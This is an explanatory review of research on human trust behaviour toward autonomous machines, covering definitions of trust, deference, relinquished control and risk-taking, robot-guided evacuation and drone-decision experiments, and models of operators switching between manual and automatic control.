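# Trust behaviour towards autonomous machines: deference, relinquished control and risk-taking

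## What trust is and what counts as trust behaviour

Trust is an attitude, the willingness to be vulnerable to what someone or something else does when the outcome is uncertain. Trust behaviour is any action that would express this attitude. Towards a machine, it consists of acting on the machine's judgement instead of one's own (deference), letting the machine work without steering or checking each step (relinquishing control), and exposing oneself to a loss if the machine fails (risk-taking). Researchers have looked for such behaviour in pilots, plant operators, drivers and people who work alongside robots.

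A supervisor at a chemical plant must decide whether a storage tank can go back into service. Last month's photographs make her suspect that one weld has corroded, so she sends an inspection robot across the tank wall. The robot picks its own route, measures the thickness of the steel and reports that the weld is sound. She does not steer it or watch its camera feed, and she does not send a technician up to measure again. She drops her suspicion and orders the refill, even though the tank will leak if the robot has misread the weld.

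The supervisor is the trustor (the one who trusts) and the robot is the trustee. She defers by letting the robot's reading override her own suspicion, relinquishes control by leaving the joystick alone, and takes a risk by filling the tank when she could safely have kept it empty for another day. She also relies on the robot, because whether the tank holds now depends on how well the robot measured. Reliance in this sense depends on her situation, not her state of mind. If the plant manager had ordered her to go by the robot's reading, she would rely on it just as much even if she thought it worthless.

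Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, described automation as technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes". That covers both a simple thickness alarm and the robot. Autonomy is the extent to which a machine chooses and carries out its actions without human direction. The robot has more autonomy than the alarm because it plans its own route. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) also treats self-governance as the main difference between automation and autonomy, but it cites a stricter definition of autonomy, under which the system must also learn and permanently change what it can do. A robot that only plans routes would not meet that definition.

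### Willingness, attitude, intention

Much of the research on trust in machines takes its definition of trust from a paper about people at work. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as one party's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trustor is willing because they expect the other party to do something that matters to the trustor, whether or not the trustor can monitor or control that party. Being vulnerable here means having something important to lose.

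This is why they kept trust apart from predictability. A boss who always punishes bearers of bad news is predictable, and for that reason his staff will not risk bringing him any. They also distinguished trust from cooperation, since an employee may work smoothly with a colleague she does not trust if a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. Their account also requires the trustee to be an identifiable party whom the trustor perceives as acting with volition. A farmer who plants a crop and hopes for rain takes a risk, but he does not trust the weather. It is debatable whether an inspection robot meets this condition.

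Lee and See wrote their definition of trust to cover both people and automation. Trust is "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. They were concerned about people trusting automation too much as well as too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for a day, until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits of using them.

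Lee and See placed trust among the causes of reliance on machines, using a framework by the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this sequence and reliance is the behaviour. They stressed the difference because other factors also affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator may trust a controller and intend to use it, but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Equating trust with reliance would misclassify that operator as distrustful.

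In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) argue that Lee and See's definition describes an attitude, while Mayer's describes an intention. Their example is a driver who says she trusts her navigation system to find the best route at rush hour but then stays on her usual road. They propose calling the attitude "perceived trustworthiness" and keeping "trust" for the intention, which a person forms by weighing perceived trustworthiness against perceived risk.

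The proposal places the weighing of risk one step earlier than Mayer and colleagues did. A person who is willing to be vulnerable but holds back because the situation looks too dangerous still trusts under the 1995 model, but not under the 2024 model. Mayer and colleagues also explicitly call the willingness an attitude, so the two older definitions may be closer than Wisniewski and colleagues suggest. The dispute changes little for the study of behaviour, since trust comes before action in all of these accounts, but it matters more for writing questionnaires.

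### From trust to action

The model that Mayer and colleagues built around their definition runs from what the trustor perceives to what the trustor does, and back again.

Trust begins with perceived trustworthiness, which consists of ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is specific to a domain, so a supervisor may think a robot is excellent on flat steel but poor on welds. Benevolence is the belief that the trustee wants to do the trustor good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is the belief that the trustee keeps to principles the trustor finds acceptable. Benevolence and integrity fit machines poorly. As Kohn and colleagues explain, Lee and See instead use performance (how well the machine is doing), process (how it goes about the task, and with which algorithms) and purpose (why its builders made it).

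Before they encounter any robot, supervisors also differ in how willing they are to trust. Mayer and colleagues call this propensity, a stable and general willingness to trust others. Its effect is clearest when the trustor knows nothing about the trustee, but it can also strengthen or weaken the effect of what she later perceives. Kohn and colleagues add that its influence fades as the trustor gains experience with the trustee.

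Perceived trustworthiness and propensity together produce trust, which is the willingness to rely on a machine. A person can have this willingness without taking any risk. For example, the supervisor may be entirely willing to go by the robot's readings, but she risks nothing while the tank is empty.

What she does next depends on perceived risk, which Mayer and colleagues define unusually, as her beliefs about likely gains and losses *apart from* anything to do with this trustee. These include beliefs about what the tank will hold, who works beneath it and what a day's delay would cost. She acts if her trust exceeds the perceived risk and refrains if the risk exceeds her trust. With the same trust, she might therefore refill the tank with water, relying on the robot's report, but refuse to refill it with acid. The rule has no common unit for trust and risk, so it is better at explaining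 why behaviour shifts when the stakes change than at predicting a single decision.

If she acts, she is engaging in what Mayer and colleagues call "risk taking in relationship", the behavioural link in their model. Its form varies with the situation. One of their examples is a manager who lets an employee handle an important account instead of handling it personally, which this report calls relinquished control. *Normal acts of irrational trust* (Weber, Malhotra and Murnighan, 2005) describes trusting behaviour in nearly the same terms, as accepting vulnerability in the hope of a gain that is at another person's discretion.

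Mayer and colleagues proposed that the outcome of an act of trust affects later trust indirectly, by changing how the trustor perceives the trustee's ability, benevolence and integrity at the next encounter. If a robot inspects a weld on a tank and the tank holds, the robot looks more able. That inference can be wrong, because a tank may hold for months even if the robot misread the weld.

Kohn and colleagues, who reviewed the ways researchers measure trust in automation, stress that only one of the model's six components (counting feedback as part of the outcome) is trust itself, and only one is the trustor's behaviour. They considered nine behavioural measures, including how often people comply, delegate, intervene or verify, and assigned seven to risk-taking in the relationship and none to trust. To measure trust itself, they pointed to questionnaires and physiological recordings, with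 reservations about both. So a researcher who counts how often operators accept a machine's advice has observed risk-taking and must still infer whether trust lies behind it. That inference can be wrong, because people sometimes take a risk simply as a gamble.

### Hardin's scheme and the three behaviours

Mayer's model includes behaviour but gives little detail of what it looks like when the trustee is a robot. Michael Smithson's 2018 chapter *Trusted Autonomy Under Uncertainty* is more specific. It starts from the political theorist Russell Hardin's scheme, which describes trust by the attributes of the trustor, the properties of the trustee and the context.

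Smithson adopts the scheme without Hardin's theory of why people trust. In a passage that the research project InterPARES Trust reproduces, Hardin explained trust as "encapsulated interest", meaning that I trust you because you value our relationship and so have your own reasons to take my interests into account. An inspection robot doesn't value relationships, but Smithson can still use the scheme because he treats this kind of rational choice as one way trust arises, not as the definition of trust.

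Smithson describes the trustor's part in trust as an expectation, a positive feeling, or an attitude that includes being willing to trust. For the trustee's part, he draws on a survey of 65 sources of definitions, which found that writers typically name predictability, reliability, competence, benevolence and integrity. He then divides the context into four parts.

*Dependence* is what the trustor needs the trustee to provide or do. The supervisor needs the robot to read one weld correctly, but we can't infer from this whether she would let it repair the weld.

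*Trust behaviour* is the observable part of trust. Smithson describes it as "What the trustee must do to show and bestow trust", but he must mean the trustor, since the trustor bestows trust and Smithson goes on to describe deference *to* the trustee.

The *basis* is what the trust comes from, which can be calculation, personal disposition, reputation, a shared identity, a role, or the rules of an institution. The supervisor may trust the robot without ever having studied its error rate, because she trusts the company that built it and how that company picks its engineers.

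The *stakes* are the possible benefits and costs. Money and damage count, and so do reputation and the willingness to trust again.

Smithson describes trust behaviour as a combination of deference, "relinquishment of control over or micro-management of the trustee", and the taking of relevant risks. The quoted phrase means that the trustor gives up both control and micro-management. He confirms this later in the chapter, where he holds that a trust relationship requires the trustee to have at least some freedom from surveillance and micro-management. The supervisor could hand over the task without giving up micro-management, for example by letting the robot do the whole inspection but still approving every metre of its route.

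Smithson and Mayer also differ on the role of risk. Smithson treats risk-taking as one component of trust behaviour, alongside deference and relinquished control, whereas Mayer and colleagues treat it as the whole of the behaviour. On their view, deferring or handing over a task counts only to the extent that it exposes the trustor to a loss. They would have researchers reverse-score monitoring, as a sign that the trustor is not taking a risk.

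### Distrust

A supervisor who has never heard of the inspection robot, and who climbs the tank herself, does not trust it. She does not distrust it either. Smithson separates indifference of this kind from distrust, which involves an expectation or suspicion that the other party is unreliable or ill-disposed, with supposed intentions that range from neglectful to malign. (Common usage, he notes, tends to reserve "mistrust" for doubt about someone and "distrust" for cases where no doubt remains.)

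Distrust has its own behaviours, which Smithson lists as extreme vigilance, attempts to escape any dependence on the distrusted party, and attempts to control it. A supervisor who distrusts a robot might send a technician to repeat each of its measurements, campaign to have it removed from the site, or insist on driving it by hand. An indifferent supervisor would not make the effort. A researcher who recorded only whether each supervisor accepted the robot's report would miss this difference.

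Researchers use the word "distrust" in different ways. Lee and See apply it to trust that falls short of what the automation can do. "Undertrust" is a clearer name for this, since a person may trust a machine moderately, but less than it deserves, without suspecting it of anything. Researchers also disagree about whether trust and distrust exclude each other. The most widely used questionnaire with a cited source, according to Kohn and colleagues, treats them as opposite ends of one scale, while other authors hold that a person can have both at once. For example, the supervisor might trust the robot's thickness gauge but suspect that its software hides its own faults.

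### When the parts separate

Deference, relinquished control and risk-taking occur together in the opening scene, but they can also occur separately. The supervisor might drive the robot by joystick over the whole weld and then accept its reading against her own opinion, deferring to it without handing over control. Or she might let it roam unsupervised over a tank that is due for scrap, where the reading changes nothing. She would then have handed over control with nothing at stake. By Mayer's standard this is not trusting action, although an observer using a checklist might well count it as such because the robot is working alone.

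A person can also give up control and take a risk without deferring. Suppose the robot's job is to tighten a flange on a live pipe, and the supervisor has already decided that the flange needs tightening. She lets the robot do the work and will bear the loss if it slips, but there is no judgement from the robot for her to accept over her own.

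## Deferring to the machine's judgement

An inspection robot, unlike one that only tightens a flange, gives its supervisor a judgement. She defers when she acts on that judgement despite disagreeing with it, or without using her own. In the storage tank case the two judgements conflicted, but a supervisor can also defer without a conflict. For example, she might choose not to study last month's available photographs because the robot will report within the hour, then act on its report without forming a judgement of her own.

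Agreement, compliance and obedience can each be mistaken for deference. If the supervisor already thought the weld was sound, she and the robot merely agree, and her refilling the tank doesn't show what she would do if they disagreed. Compliance means doing what the machine recommends or signals, whether or not the person would have done it anyway, so it covers both a supervisor who defers and one who already agreed. Obedience means following an order because of who gives it, as when the supervisor relies on the robot's reading because the plant manager told her to.

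People can obey robots too. The review *Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a very human-like robot got participants to carry out morally controversial requests that broke existing rules. Participants could have complied without thinking the robot was right about anything. Deference involves what the review calls epistemic trust, which concerns the quality of a robot's information, rather than pragmatic trust, which concerns its physical capabilities.

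### Reasons that replace other reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that accepting an authority's decision gives people a reason that replaces their earlier ones, which he called a pre-emptive reason. Two parties who take a dispute to an arbitrator want a decision that settles what they should do. The arbitrator bases it on the considerations they have been arguing about, so if they then weighed the decision against those considerations, they would count them twice and be back in the dispute. The simplest account of the supervisor's decision, by contrast, is that she weighs the evidence and gives the robot's reading against corrosion more weight than the photographs that suggest it.

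Linda Zagzebski applied the idea to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She holds that an authority's belief gives me a reason to believe the same thing, and that this reason replaces my other reasons on the matter rather than adding to them. Arnon Keren applied the idea to trust in *Trust and Belief* (2014). For Keren, someone who trusts has a pre-emptive reason not to take precautions against the trustee's failure. A supervisor who sends a technician to repeat the measurement "just to be safe" would then not be trusting the robot, however highly she rated it.

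The main argument for pre-emption is that it gives better results when the authority is more reliable than oneself. Suppose the robot judges 90 welds in 100 correctly and the supervisor 70, the only possible verdicts are "sound" and "corroded", and their mistakes are independent. On average, they will both be right on 63 welds and both wrong on 3. They will disagree on the other 34, where the robot will be right 27 times and the supervisor 7 times. If she always adopts the robot's verdict, she gets 90 welds right. If she keeps to her own view in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she gets 80.

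The main objection is that her own reasons may help her tell when the robot is wrong. If she could recognise five of the seven welds on which she is right and the robot is wrong, and deferred on all the others, she would get 95 right. Her reasons also protect her against gross errors. Jennifer Lackey argues against Zagzebski that a person who has set aside everything she knows about a question cannot notice when the authority's answer is outrageous.

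Raz's partial reply was to distinguish great mistakes from clear ones. The answer to a long sum may be wrong by thousands, and nobody could tell without redoing the sum. But if all the numbers were whole and the answer contains a fraction, the mistake is obvious, even if it is tiny. In the same way, the supervisor can reject a reading that makes the tank wall ten metres thick and still defer on whether it is eight millimetres or nine. This makes the account workable for everyday use, but it also makes pre-emption conditional. She has to use enough of her own judgement to catch the clear mistakes, and she needs grounds for thinking that the machine is the better judge.

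### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that to trust something, in his sense, is to rely on it while putting its reliability out of mind. This kind of trust extends to things nobody would call an authority, such as a climbing rope or the ground. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes has to rely on the ground, but she doesn't trust it, because she tests each step before committing her weight. She does trust the ground when she walks on a pavement while thinking about something else.

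The attitude is a general disposition, so it comes in degrees and survives an occasional doubt. It can also follow careful thought, as when a climber inspects a rope thoroughly, decides it is good, and then stops thinking about it. Nguyen argues that people with limited time and attention need such attitudes, because they cannot keep checking everything they depend on. His example from software is an online calendar. The user simply goes to the events it lists.

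In the tank example, Keren's supervisor may be well aware of her reasons for taking precautions but treats them as no longer hers to act on. On Nguyen's account, the supervisor reads the robot's figure and moves on to the next job without considering whether the gauge works.

The standard objection comes from Annette Baier, whose work shaped the modern philosophical debate about trust. She held that trust can be betrayed, whereas mere reliance can only be disappointed. Suppose I use your daily walk past my door as a signal to leave for class. If you stay at home one day, I have no complaint against you, but I would if you had promised to knock. A rope cannot make promises, so on this view "trusting" a rope is only a loose way of saying that we rely on it.

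Nguyen accepts betrayal as the test of trust and argues that our trust in objects can meet it. We build some objects into our own thinking and acting, and when they fail we feel betrayed much as we do by a faltering memory or shaking hands. He does not claim that a rope deserves moral blame. He regards the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust among others, so he does not want to replace the accounts of trust between people. Sanford Goldberg's rival explanation is that the feeling of betrayal is directed at the people who designed the object. Nguyen answers that a climber who wonders about an old rope is asking what has happened to this particular rope, not whether its manufacturer meant well.

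Researchers who study behaviour may find it hard to tell an unquestioning person from an inattentive one. Aroyo and colleagues distinguish complacency, a loss of vigilance over how a system is working, from overtrust, in which a person actively assumes that the system can do more than it can. Either could explain why someone never checks a gauge.

### Measuring how often people give way

Most studies of alarms and detection aids measure deference indirectly, using two rates. The first, compliance, is the share of the aid's alarms that the person confirms. The second is the share of the aid's silences that the person accepts. Many papers call this second rate "reliance", a word that has a wider meaning here.

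Suppose an aid at an airport flags 40 bags and the screener confirms 36 of them. Her compliance is 36/40, or 90%. Suppose also that she would have flagged 30 of the 40 without help, and that she confirmed all 30. Her deference can be measured only on the other 10 bags, where the aid's judgement differed from the one she would have made. She confirmed 6 of those, so her rate of deference is 60%.

If *C* is her compliance and *a* is the share of the aid's alarms that fall on bags she would have flagged anyway, her rate of deference is (*C* − *a*)/(1 − *a*), provided that an alarm never leads her to clear a bag she would have flagged unaided. Here that is (0.90 − 0.75)/(1 − 0.75) = 0.60. A colleague with the same 90% compliance who would have flagged 36 of the bags unaided has a deference rate of zero.

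The rate at which a screener accepts the aid's silences can be even more misleading, because most bags are harmless and she would pass most of them anyway. If the aid is silent on 160 bags and she passes 156, she has accepted 97.5% of its silences. But if she would have stopped 12 of those bags on her own, including the 4 she did stop, she deferred to the aid on 8 of the 12, or 67%.

In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) had certified screeners and students look for guns and knives in 265 X-ray images, half of which contained one. Half of each group had an automated aid, which they could switch off. The aid never missed a weapon, but it sometimes raised false alarms or marked the wrong object. Among participants who used it, screeners followed the aid more often than students did. They confirmed 76% of its alarms,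 compared with 58% for students, and accepted 96% of its all-clear messages, compared with 88%.

The screeners' performance suggests that they were not more deferential than the students, despite their higher compliance. They detected weapons about equally well with and without the aid (2.33 against 2.29 on a standard index of detection), whereas the students improved from 1.15 to 1.49 with it. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that the screeners used the aid to confirm decisions they had reached through their own expertise, while the students used it as a guide, although nobody asked the participants directly.

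They also take the closeness of the screeners' 76% to the 75% of alarms that were correct as a sign that experts judge the aid's reliability well. The match may have a simpler explanation, because a screener who can recognise a knife will confirm most of the true alarms and reject most of the false ones, and so end up near 75% even if she ignores the aid. The formula cannot rule this out. It even counts a screener as compliant if she rejects a bag because of an object other than the one the aid marked.

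A researcher can find out what a person would have decided alone by asking for an answer before showing the machine's. The person then sees the machine's answer and answers again. The switching rate is the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the machine's answer. It measures deference much better than compliance does, but still imperfectly, because some people would change an uncertain answer just because they were asked twice, and others may stick to an answer because they have already given it.

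### The evacuation experiments

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known demonstration of people following a robot despite good evidence that they shouldn't. Each participant watched the robot perform an ordinary task, then chose whether to follow it in a mock fire.

According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the volunteers, mostly college students, did not know the real purpose of the study. A hidden researcher controlled a brightly coloured robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, which led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. For some, it went into the wrong room first and circled twice before it found the right one. While the volunteer read behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway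 with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, they saw smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs and pointing with white arms to an exit at the back of the building. They could also leave through the doorway they had come in by, which was marked with exit signs.

All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot. Half of them had watched it guide badly only minutes before.

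The team then ran exploratory studies with worse failures. In some, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter told the volunteer that it had broken down. In others, during the emergency, it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit and an entrance blocked by furniture. Most people still did not leave by the way they had entered, though this does not mean that they walked into the dark room. R&D World reports Robinette's count for all 42 volunteers: 37 followed the robot's instructions, 2 waited beside it for more, and 3 left through the marked exit. Of the 16 people in the exploratory runs (the 42 minus the 26 in the main experiment), 11 followed, 2 waited and 3 left.

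The experiment did not record where each volunteer would have gone without a robot, so it measures compliance, and we have to infer deference. That inference is fairly good because the robot sent its followers away from the entrance they knew, whereas Georgia Tech Research Institute notes earlier research in which people sometimes ignored nearby emergency exits and headed for the familiar entrance.

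It is much less certain that participants followed the robot because they trusted its judgement. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers raised. Participants may have known they were in no real danger, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow to complete the experiment. The researchers also suggested that the robot had become an authority figure under the pressure of the moment, which would make the behaviour closer to obedience.

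The possibility that the volunteers felt safe is hard to dismiss. Anyone who assumed that a university would not lead its volunteers into a fire could follow the robot without feeling at risk, and was trusting the experimenters more than the machine. Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues concede in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), which shares an author with the 2016 study, that it is difficult to create a convincing sham emergency when people know they are in an experiment, and that the validity of the data is uncertain if the emergency is unconvincing.

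Politeness and a wish to finish the experiment explain the exploratory runs less well. Either motive should have applied just as strongly when the robot pointed to the dark room, yet errors during the emergency were the only thing the researchers found that discouraged people from following it. The volunteers seem to have judged the robot to some extent, but on what it was doing at the time and hardly at all on what it had done a few minutes earlier.

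A virtual version of the task gave a different result. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, asked online workers to find their way out of an office-like maze twice and offered them a robot guide each time. The robot either went straight to the exit, wandered before finding it, or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. In the emergency version, a countdown gave players 60 seconds to "survive". Among the people who had used the robot in round one, 29 of the 30 with a good guide chose it again, but only 31 of the 60 with a bad one did. Whether the bad guide had wandered or had failed to reach the exit made no significant difference.

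In another version, the players risked a bonus of up to a dollar instead of their simulated lives, and 42 of 60 chose to use the bad robot again. Nearly half of those 42 did not say that they trusted it, and some said they chose it out of curiosity.

Time to think may explain why a single failure led half of the players in the virtual emergency to reject the robot, but none of the volunteers in the smoke-filled hallway. The maze was also timed, but players chose whether to take the robot before the clock started, without hurry and with the last round fresh in their minds. The volunteers had to decide with an alarm sounding and the robot already pointing. The comparison is consistent with the idea that people under pressure take the guidance in front of them, but does not establish it, because the two studies also differed in their participants, in the robot's physical presence and in the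 alternative to following it. Players who turned down the robot had to search an unknown maze, while the volunteers already knew a way out.

In a later simulation of an emergency evacuation, a robot pointed one way while a crowd of animated figures moved another. People were more likely to follow the robot if it explained its directions (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020, *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*).

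Nayyar, Paik and colleagues' *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), a physical study, came closer to the original. Smoke alarms went off four minutes after each participant sat down to read, and a remotely operated robot led the way to a more distant exit that the participant did not know. Twelve of 14 participants followed it. The robot had made no mistakes beforehand, so the study supports the finding that people follow a robot to an unfamiliar exit, but does not test whether they still follow one that has already guided them badly.

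In 2022, Wagner and colleagues described a virtual-reality experiment, then still under way, that addresses the worry that some participants may follow a robot just to finish the experiment. The robot first tells participants that they may leave by any exit and has them lead the way out of a building. It then makes two obvious navigation errors in another building before a fire or a gunman appears.

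### Reversing a decision to kill

Unlike the evacuation studies, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) asked people for their own judgement first, so it could measure switching directly.

Participants played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight aerial photographs for about two thirds of a second each. Every photograph was marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. A robot then gave its opinion. The participant answered and rated their confidence again, then chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw. To make participants feel the stakes, the researchers had first shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the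 damage from a drone strike.

The robot described itself as fallible and left the final decision to the participant. It did not process the images. It disagreed with the participant's first answer in half of the trials, regardless of whether that answer was right, so its advice was no more accurate than chance. Participants never learned which answers were correct.

In the first experiment, 135 students in a laboratory switched to the robot's answer in 58.3% of disagreements. In the second, 423 people online switched in 67.3%. When the robot agreed with them, participants changed their answer in only 1.2% and 2.2% of cases. When deciding about the missile after a disagreement, they acted against their own first identification in 61.9% and 66.7% of cases.

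Switching made participants less accurate. On the trials where the robot disagreed, students' accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, and online participants' accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. Part of this drop was built into the design, because a robot that disagrees with a correct answer to a two-choice question must be wrong. If students had switched to the robot's answer every time, their accuracy would have fallen to about 28%.

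These figures might reflect social pressure more than deference. The humanoid robot thanked people for changing their minds, and repeated its objection before the missile decision if they had not. Holbrook and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence against this reading. First, people who rated the robot as more intelligent switched more often, which suggests that they gave way at least partly because they thought it competent. But the ratings came after the task, and someone who had just deferred to the robot several times might rate it highly to make sense of having done so. The second kind of evidence is stronger. In the second experiment, one group worked with a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box and did not react to their choices. They still switched in 65.1% of disagreements, compared with 67.9% for the humanoid. In the first experiment, it also made no difference whether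 the humanoid was in the room or on a screen.

The design lacked a comparison in which people answered twice without hearing from a robot in between. Average confidence in the first answers was only about 55 out of 100, so some people might have changed their minds unprompted. Such changes could explain some of the switching rate of about 60%, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

Students who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had started with an average confidence of 66, while those who switched had started at 49. If the robot's verdict had replaced the students' own reasons, as the pre-emption account holds, the strength of those reasons should not have mattered. The students seem to have weighed the robot's answer against their own reasons, although a defender of pre-emption could say that they treated the robot as an authority only when they felt unable to judge for themselves.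 The confidence ratings also fit poorly with the account of trust as an unquestioning attitude. After switching, the students' confidence was still about 48, so they acted on the robot's answer without having settled the question in their own minds.

The participants who switched to the robot's answers overtrusted it in the sense that its performance did not warrant their trust, but they had little chance of finding that out. Their only clue was how often it disagreed with them. If a student is right 72% of the time and a robot 90%, and their errors are independent, they should disagree in about a third of the trials. Disagreement in half of the trials suggests that one of them is guessing. A student who felt unsure of nearly every answer could easily conclude that she was the one guessing, and in the second experiment participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves (3.78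 against 2.85 on a five-point scale).

Holbrook and colleagues stress that neither sample consisted of soldiers and that the task does not resemble real target identification. They call for tests with people who have relevant training. They also suggest countermeasures, such as making people deliberate before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Their own participants, however, had already committed to an answer, with as much time as they wanted, before the robot gave its opinion. This let the researchers measure deference, but it usually did not stop participants from deferring.

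## Handing over control and not taking it back

The people who played drone operators often adopted the robot's judgement, but they kept control and never let it fire the missile. Control over a task is the authority to start, steer and stop it, and to override whoever or whatever is carrying it out. A person can hand over part of this authority and keep the rest.

Delegation means assigning a task to a machine on one's own initiative. Non-intervention means leaving the machine alone while still able to override it. A person can also give up the ability to override it.

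An aircraft captain who engages the autopilot delegates the flying to it and, while she leaves it engaged, refrains from intervening. Her first officer also refrains from intervening, although he delegated nothing. Both can still override the autopilot by switching it off.

A lift passenger hands over control of her journey when she presses the button for the ninth floor instead of taking the stairs. She cannot steer between floors, and in many lifts she can do little except ring for help. Since she has no way to take back control during the ride, only her decision to get in can be evidence that she trusts the lift.

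A robot with a stop button out of reach seems to let people take back control, as an autopilot does, but they can't, just as they can't in a lift. Suppose a supervisor at a chemical plant watches a robot arm tighten a flange on a live pipe. She would need four seconds to reach the stop button, but a slipping wrench would crack the pipe in two seconds. The plant's rules give her an override, but she doesn't have one in practice, because she can't notice the fault, decide and act before the damage is done. She gave up the override herself if she chose to stand that far away, but if the plant's engineers put the button there, they took it from her.

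*Humans and Automation* (1997) describes the use of automation as its "voluntary activation or disengagement" by human operators. This covers delegating a task and taking it back, but not the time in between, when the operator could intervene and does not. The survey *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette, 2020) describes a supervisor who delegates tasks to a robot, oversees it and may take control if it goes wrong. If she has little trust in the robot, she may refuse to delegate to it or may disable it. A researcher who counts only interventions would miss the refusals, because the supervisor cannot interrupt a task she never delegated.

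Schoeller, Miller and colleagues (2021) propose instead, in *Trust as Extended Control*, that trusting a machine extends a person's control. Once a driver can predict how her car will respond, she thinks "I am driving to Liverpool" rather than "I am driving my car". They describe trust as a sense of virtual control over the machine that depends on feedback from its actions.

The two descriptions are compatible if they refer to control over different things. The supervisor gives up control over the robot's movements and gains influence over a tank wall she could not easily reach. Smithson describes trust as a similar trade, in which the trustor accepts more uncertainty about how the trustee will reach her goal in return for less uncertainty about whether it will be reached. But the idea of extended control fits the lift badly, because the passenger gets almost no say in what happens between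 floors, however well she can predict it.

### The pasteurisation plant

In the classic experiments on when people hand over control, Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray let operators of a computer-simulated pasteurisation plant choose between running part of the process by hand and leaving it to an automatic controller. They found a high positive correlation between trust in the automation and use of it, and operators did the job themselves when they distrusted it.

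John Lee, who later wrote the 2004 review with See, continued this work with Moray. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) describes their first experiment, in which participants ran a simulated orange juice plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. Lee and Moray introduced transient and continuous faults, and measured performance as the plant's total output divided by its total input.

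Trust fell when a fault occurred and when performance dropped, but the effects of a fault were spread over several trials. Lee and Moray therefore modelled trust after each trial as a weighted sum of trust after the previous trial and the performance and faults in the current and previous trials, plus random noise. The first term gives trust inertia, so an operator who trusted the plant before a bad trial still trusts it somewhat afterwards.

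Trust alone did not explain how much operators used a plant's three automatic controllers in the second of four experiments in Lee's (1992) *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*. Operators also rated their confidence in running the plant by hand, and Lee tracked their use of each controller. A model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in use.

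Lee and Moray reported in 1994 that people use the automatic controller when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in their own skill. Individual biases shift this balance point, so some operators prefer manual control even when they rate the controller above themselves. Giving each operator a separate bias also makes a model easier to fit, but the biases were probably more than a statistical convenience. Lee repeated the result in a third experiment with different faults and found that the biases corresponded to the operators' general attitudes towards automation.

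Under this rule, the share of time under automatic control is a poor measure of trust on its own, because it also depends on how operators rate their own skill. An operator who rates her trust in the controller at 4 and her own skill at 3 hands over the plant, while a colleague who rates them at 8 and 9 keeps control, even though her trust rating is twice as high.

It is less clear what operators base their decision on when they first hand over control, before they have seen much of the machine. Muir's theory held that trust would grow out of predictability, then dependability, then faith. Muir and Moray found the reverse order, which would mean that people start with faith in the machine's future performance and only later judge it by its record. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the procedure with undergraduates and found that faith was not the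 best predictor of overall trust. This disagreement does not affect the link between trust and use.

### A model of switching

In 2006 Gao and Lee turned the rule into a model that follows an operator from one decision to the next. As Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues set it out, trust after trial *n* is

*T*(*n*) = (1 − *s*) × *T*(*n* − 1) + *s* × *B*(*n*)

where *B*(*n*) is the operator's current belief about what the controller can do, and *s*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly trust follows that belief. Self-confidence, *SC*(*n*), changes in the same way, with the operator's belief about her own manual skill in place of *B*. Her preference for the controller is *P*(*n*) = *T*(*n*) − *SC*(*n*). The full model adds random fluctuations, which the following example leaves out.

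All the numbers here are invented. An operator begins with trust of 8 and a constant self-confidence of 6. With *s* = 0.3, a fault lowers her belief about the controller from 8 to 3 for three trials, and then the controller recovers. She uses the controller whenever *P* is above zero.

| Trial | Belief about controller | Trust | Preference | Choice for next trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 8 | 8.00 | +2.00 | Automatic |
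| 1 (fault) | 3 | 6.50 | +0.50 | Automatic |
| 2 (fault) | 3 | 5.45 | −0.55 | Manual |
| 3 (fault) | 3 | 4.72 | −1.28 | Manual |
| 4 (recovered) | 8 | 5.70 | −0.30 | Manual |
| 5 (recovered) | 8 | 6.39 | +0.39 | Automatic |

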